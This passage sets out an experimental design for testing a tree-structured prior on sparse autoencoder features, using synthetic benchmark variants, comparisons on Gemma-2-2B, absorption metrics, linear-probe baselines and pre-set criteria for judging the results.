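The standard settings favour the proposed prior, because a child's strength scales with its parent's. A fair test needs several versions of the data:

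| Version of the data | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Standard settings | recovery when the prior is nearly right |
| Unrelated parent and child strengths | dependence on the assumption about strengths |
| No trees | whether the model finds a hierarchy that isn't there |
| Some features with two parents | behaviour when no single tree is correct |
| Features that persist across samples | the effect of dependent tokens |

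The benchmark draws its samples independently, so the last version needs a small extension. The generator decides which features fire by comparing Gaussian variables $\mathbf{g}_t$ with thresholds. These variables could depend on the previous sample:

$$\mathbf{g}_t = \rho\,\mathbf{g}_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\mathbf{e}_t$$

If $\mathbf{e}_t$ has the original distribution, this makes features persist without changing how often they are active before the tree rules apply.

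*SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are true features. This width works well for measuring hedging, but it is too small to test whether a nonparametric model finds the right number of features. A second run should therefore allow 32,768 nodes and test whether the number in use settles near the true count of 16,384.

When the true features are known, latents can be matched to them. Absorption is then the share of cases in which a parent feature and its child are both present and the child's latent fires but the parent's doesn't. A false parent is a link between latents whose true features aren't ancestor and descendant. Matryoshka SAEs don't specify links between latents, so every model should also be scored on links that the same rule extracts from its activations.

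### Testing on a language model

The next test could use the same layer, dictionary size and number of tokens as the main Gemma-2-2B experiment by Bussmann and colleagues. Comparing the following models would separate the contributions of the gate, the learned frequencies and the reconstruction error at each level:

| Model | Parent gate | Learned frequencies | Error at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
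| BatchTopK SAE | no | no | no |
| Matryoshka SAE | no | no | yes |
| Tree SAE | yes | no | yes |
| Tree prior, equal frequencies | yes | no | no |
| Tree prior | yes | yes | no |
| Tree prior with level errors | yes | yes | yes |

All six should have the same dictionary size, average number of active latents and GPU time, including the time spent on tree changes. If the tree prior needs three encoder passes per token, the SAEs should train longer to match its GPU time. Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, since researchers usually tune a new method more than its baselines. Each method needs at least five random seeds because benchmark scores vary so much between runs.

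The spelling task covers only one kind of absorption. A broader probing test would use labelled categories with known subtypes, such as punctuation marks, and measure how often the best general latent fires on each subtype. Averaging over the whole category can hide absorption. If commas are 40% of punctuation marks, a latent that fires on every other mark but never on commas still detects 60% of punctuation marks.

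The baseline should be a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on the raw activations with the same labels. *SynthSAEBench* cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues showing that SAEs do worse than such probes. A tree prior needn't beat the probe, since the probe learns from labels and the prior doesn't. But if the probe detects commas as punctuation and the general latent doesn't, the activation contains the information and the dictionary has failed to isolate it.

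SAEs don't define a likelihood, so comparing them with a tree prior on held-out data requires a common unit. One option is the number of bits per token needed to record which latents are on, their strengths to a fixed precision, and the remaining error. For an SAE, researchers can use its training codes to estimate how often each latent is on and how its strengths are distributed. The tree prior's score has to include the KL term. Test passages must come from documents absent from the training data, or the dependence between neighbouring tokens will make every model look better than it is.

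A stability test should compare runs with different starting weights, measuring both the cosine similarity between matched latents and how often those latents have matching parents.

### Which results would count for or against the prior?

Researchers should set the criteria before running the test, because a tree model produces enough numbers that some can look good by chance.

| Measurement | Result in favour | Result against |
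|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the synthetic tree | better than a Tree SAE even with unrelated strengths | better only under the standard settings |
| Synthetic data with no trees | few links | a large, confident tree |
| Maximum number of nodes doubled | the number in use barely changes | the number in use rises to the new limit |
| Learned frequencies replaced by equal ones | absorption or false parents increase | no change, so the gate does the work |
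| Errors at each level removed | absorption stays low | absorption returns |
| Parents in different runs | mostly the same | different trees with similar likelihoods |
| General latents on each subtype | close to the linear probe | no better than a Matryoshka SAE |

The row about level errors is probably the most informative. If absorption returns without them, the Matryoshka part of the loss is still producing the general features, and the prior is only organising them. If absorption stays low both without the level errors and in the version with equal frequencies, the gate and the assumption about strengths explain the result.

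A higher held-out likelihood would not be enough to show that the prior is better at finding general features, because the prior could model the density of activations better while leaving absorption unchanged.

A tie with the Tree SAE would be harder to interpret. The proposed design removes the fixed number of active latents per level but adds a noise schedule, a temperature, a KL schedule and rules for accepting tree changes. A tie would favour the prior only if the same settings worked across several layers and models while the Tree SAE needed retuning for each.
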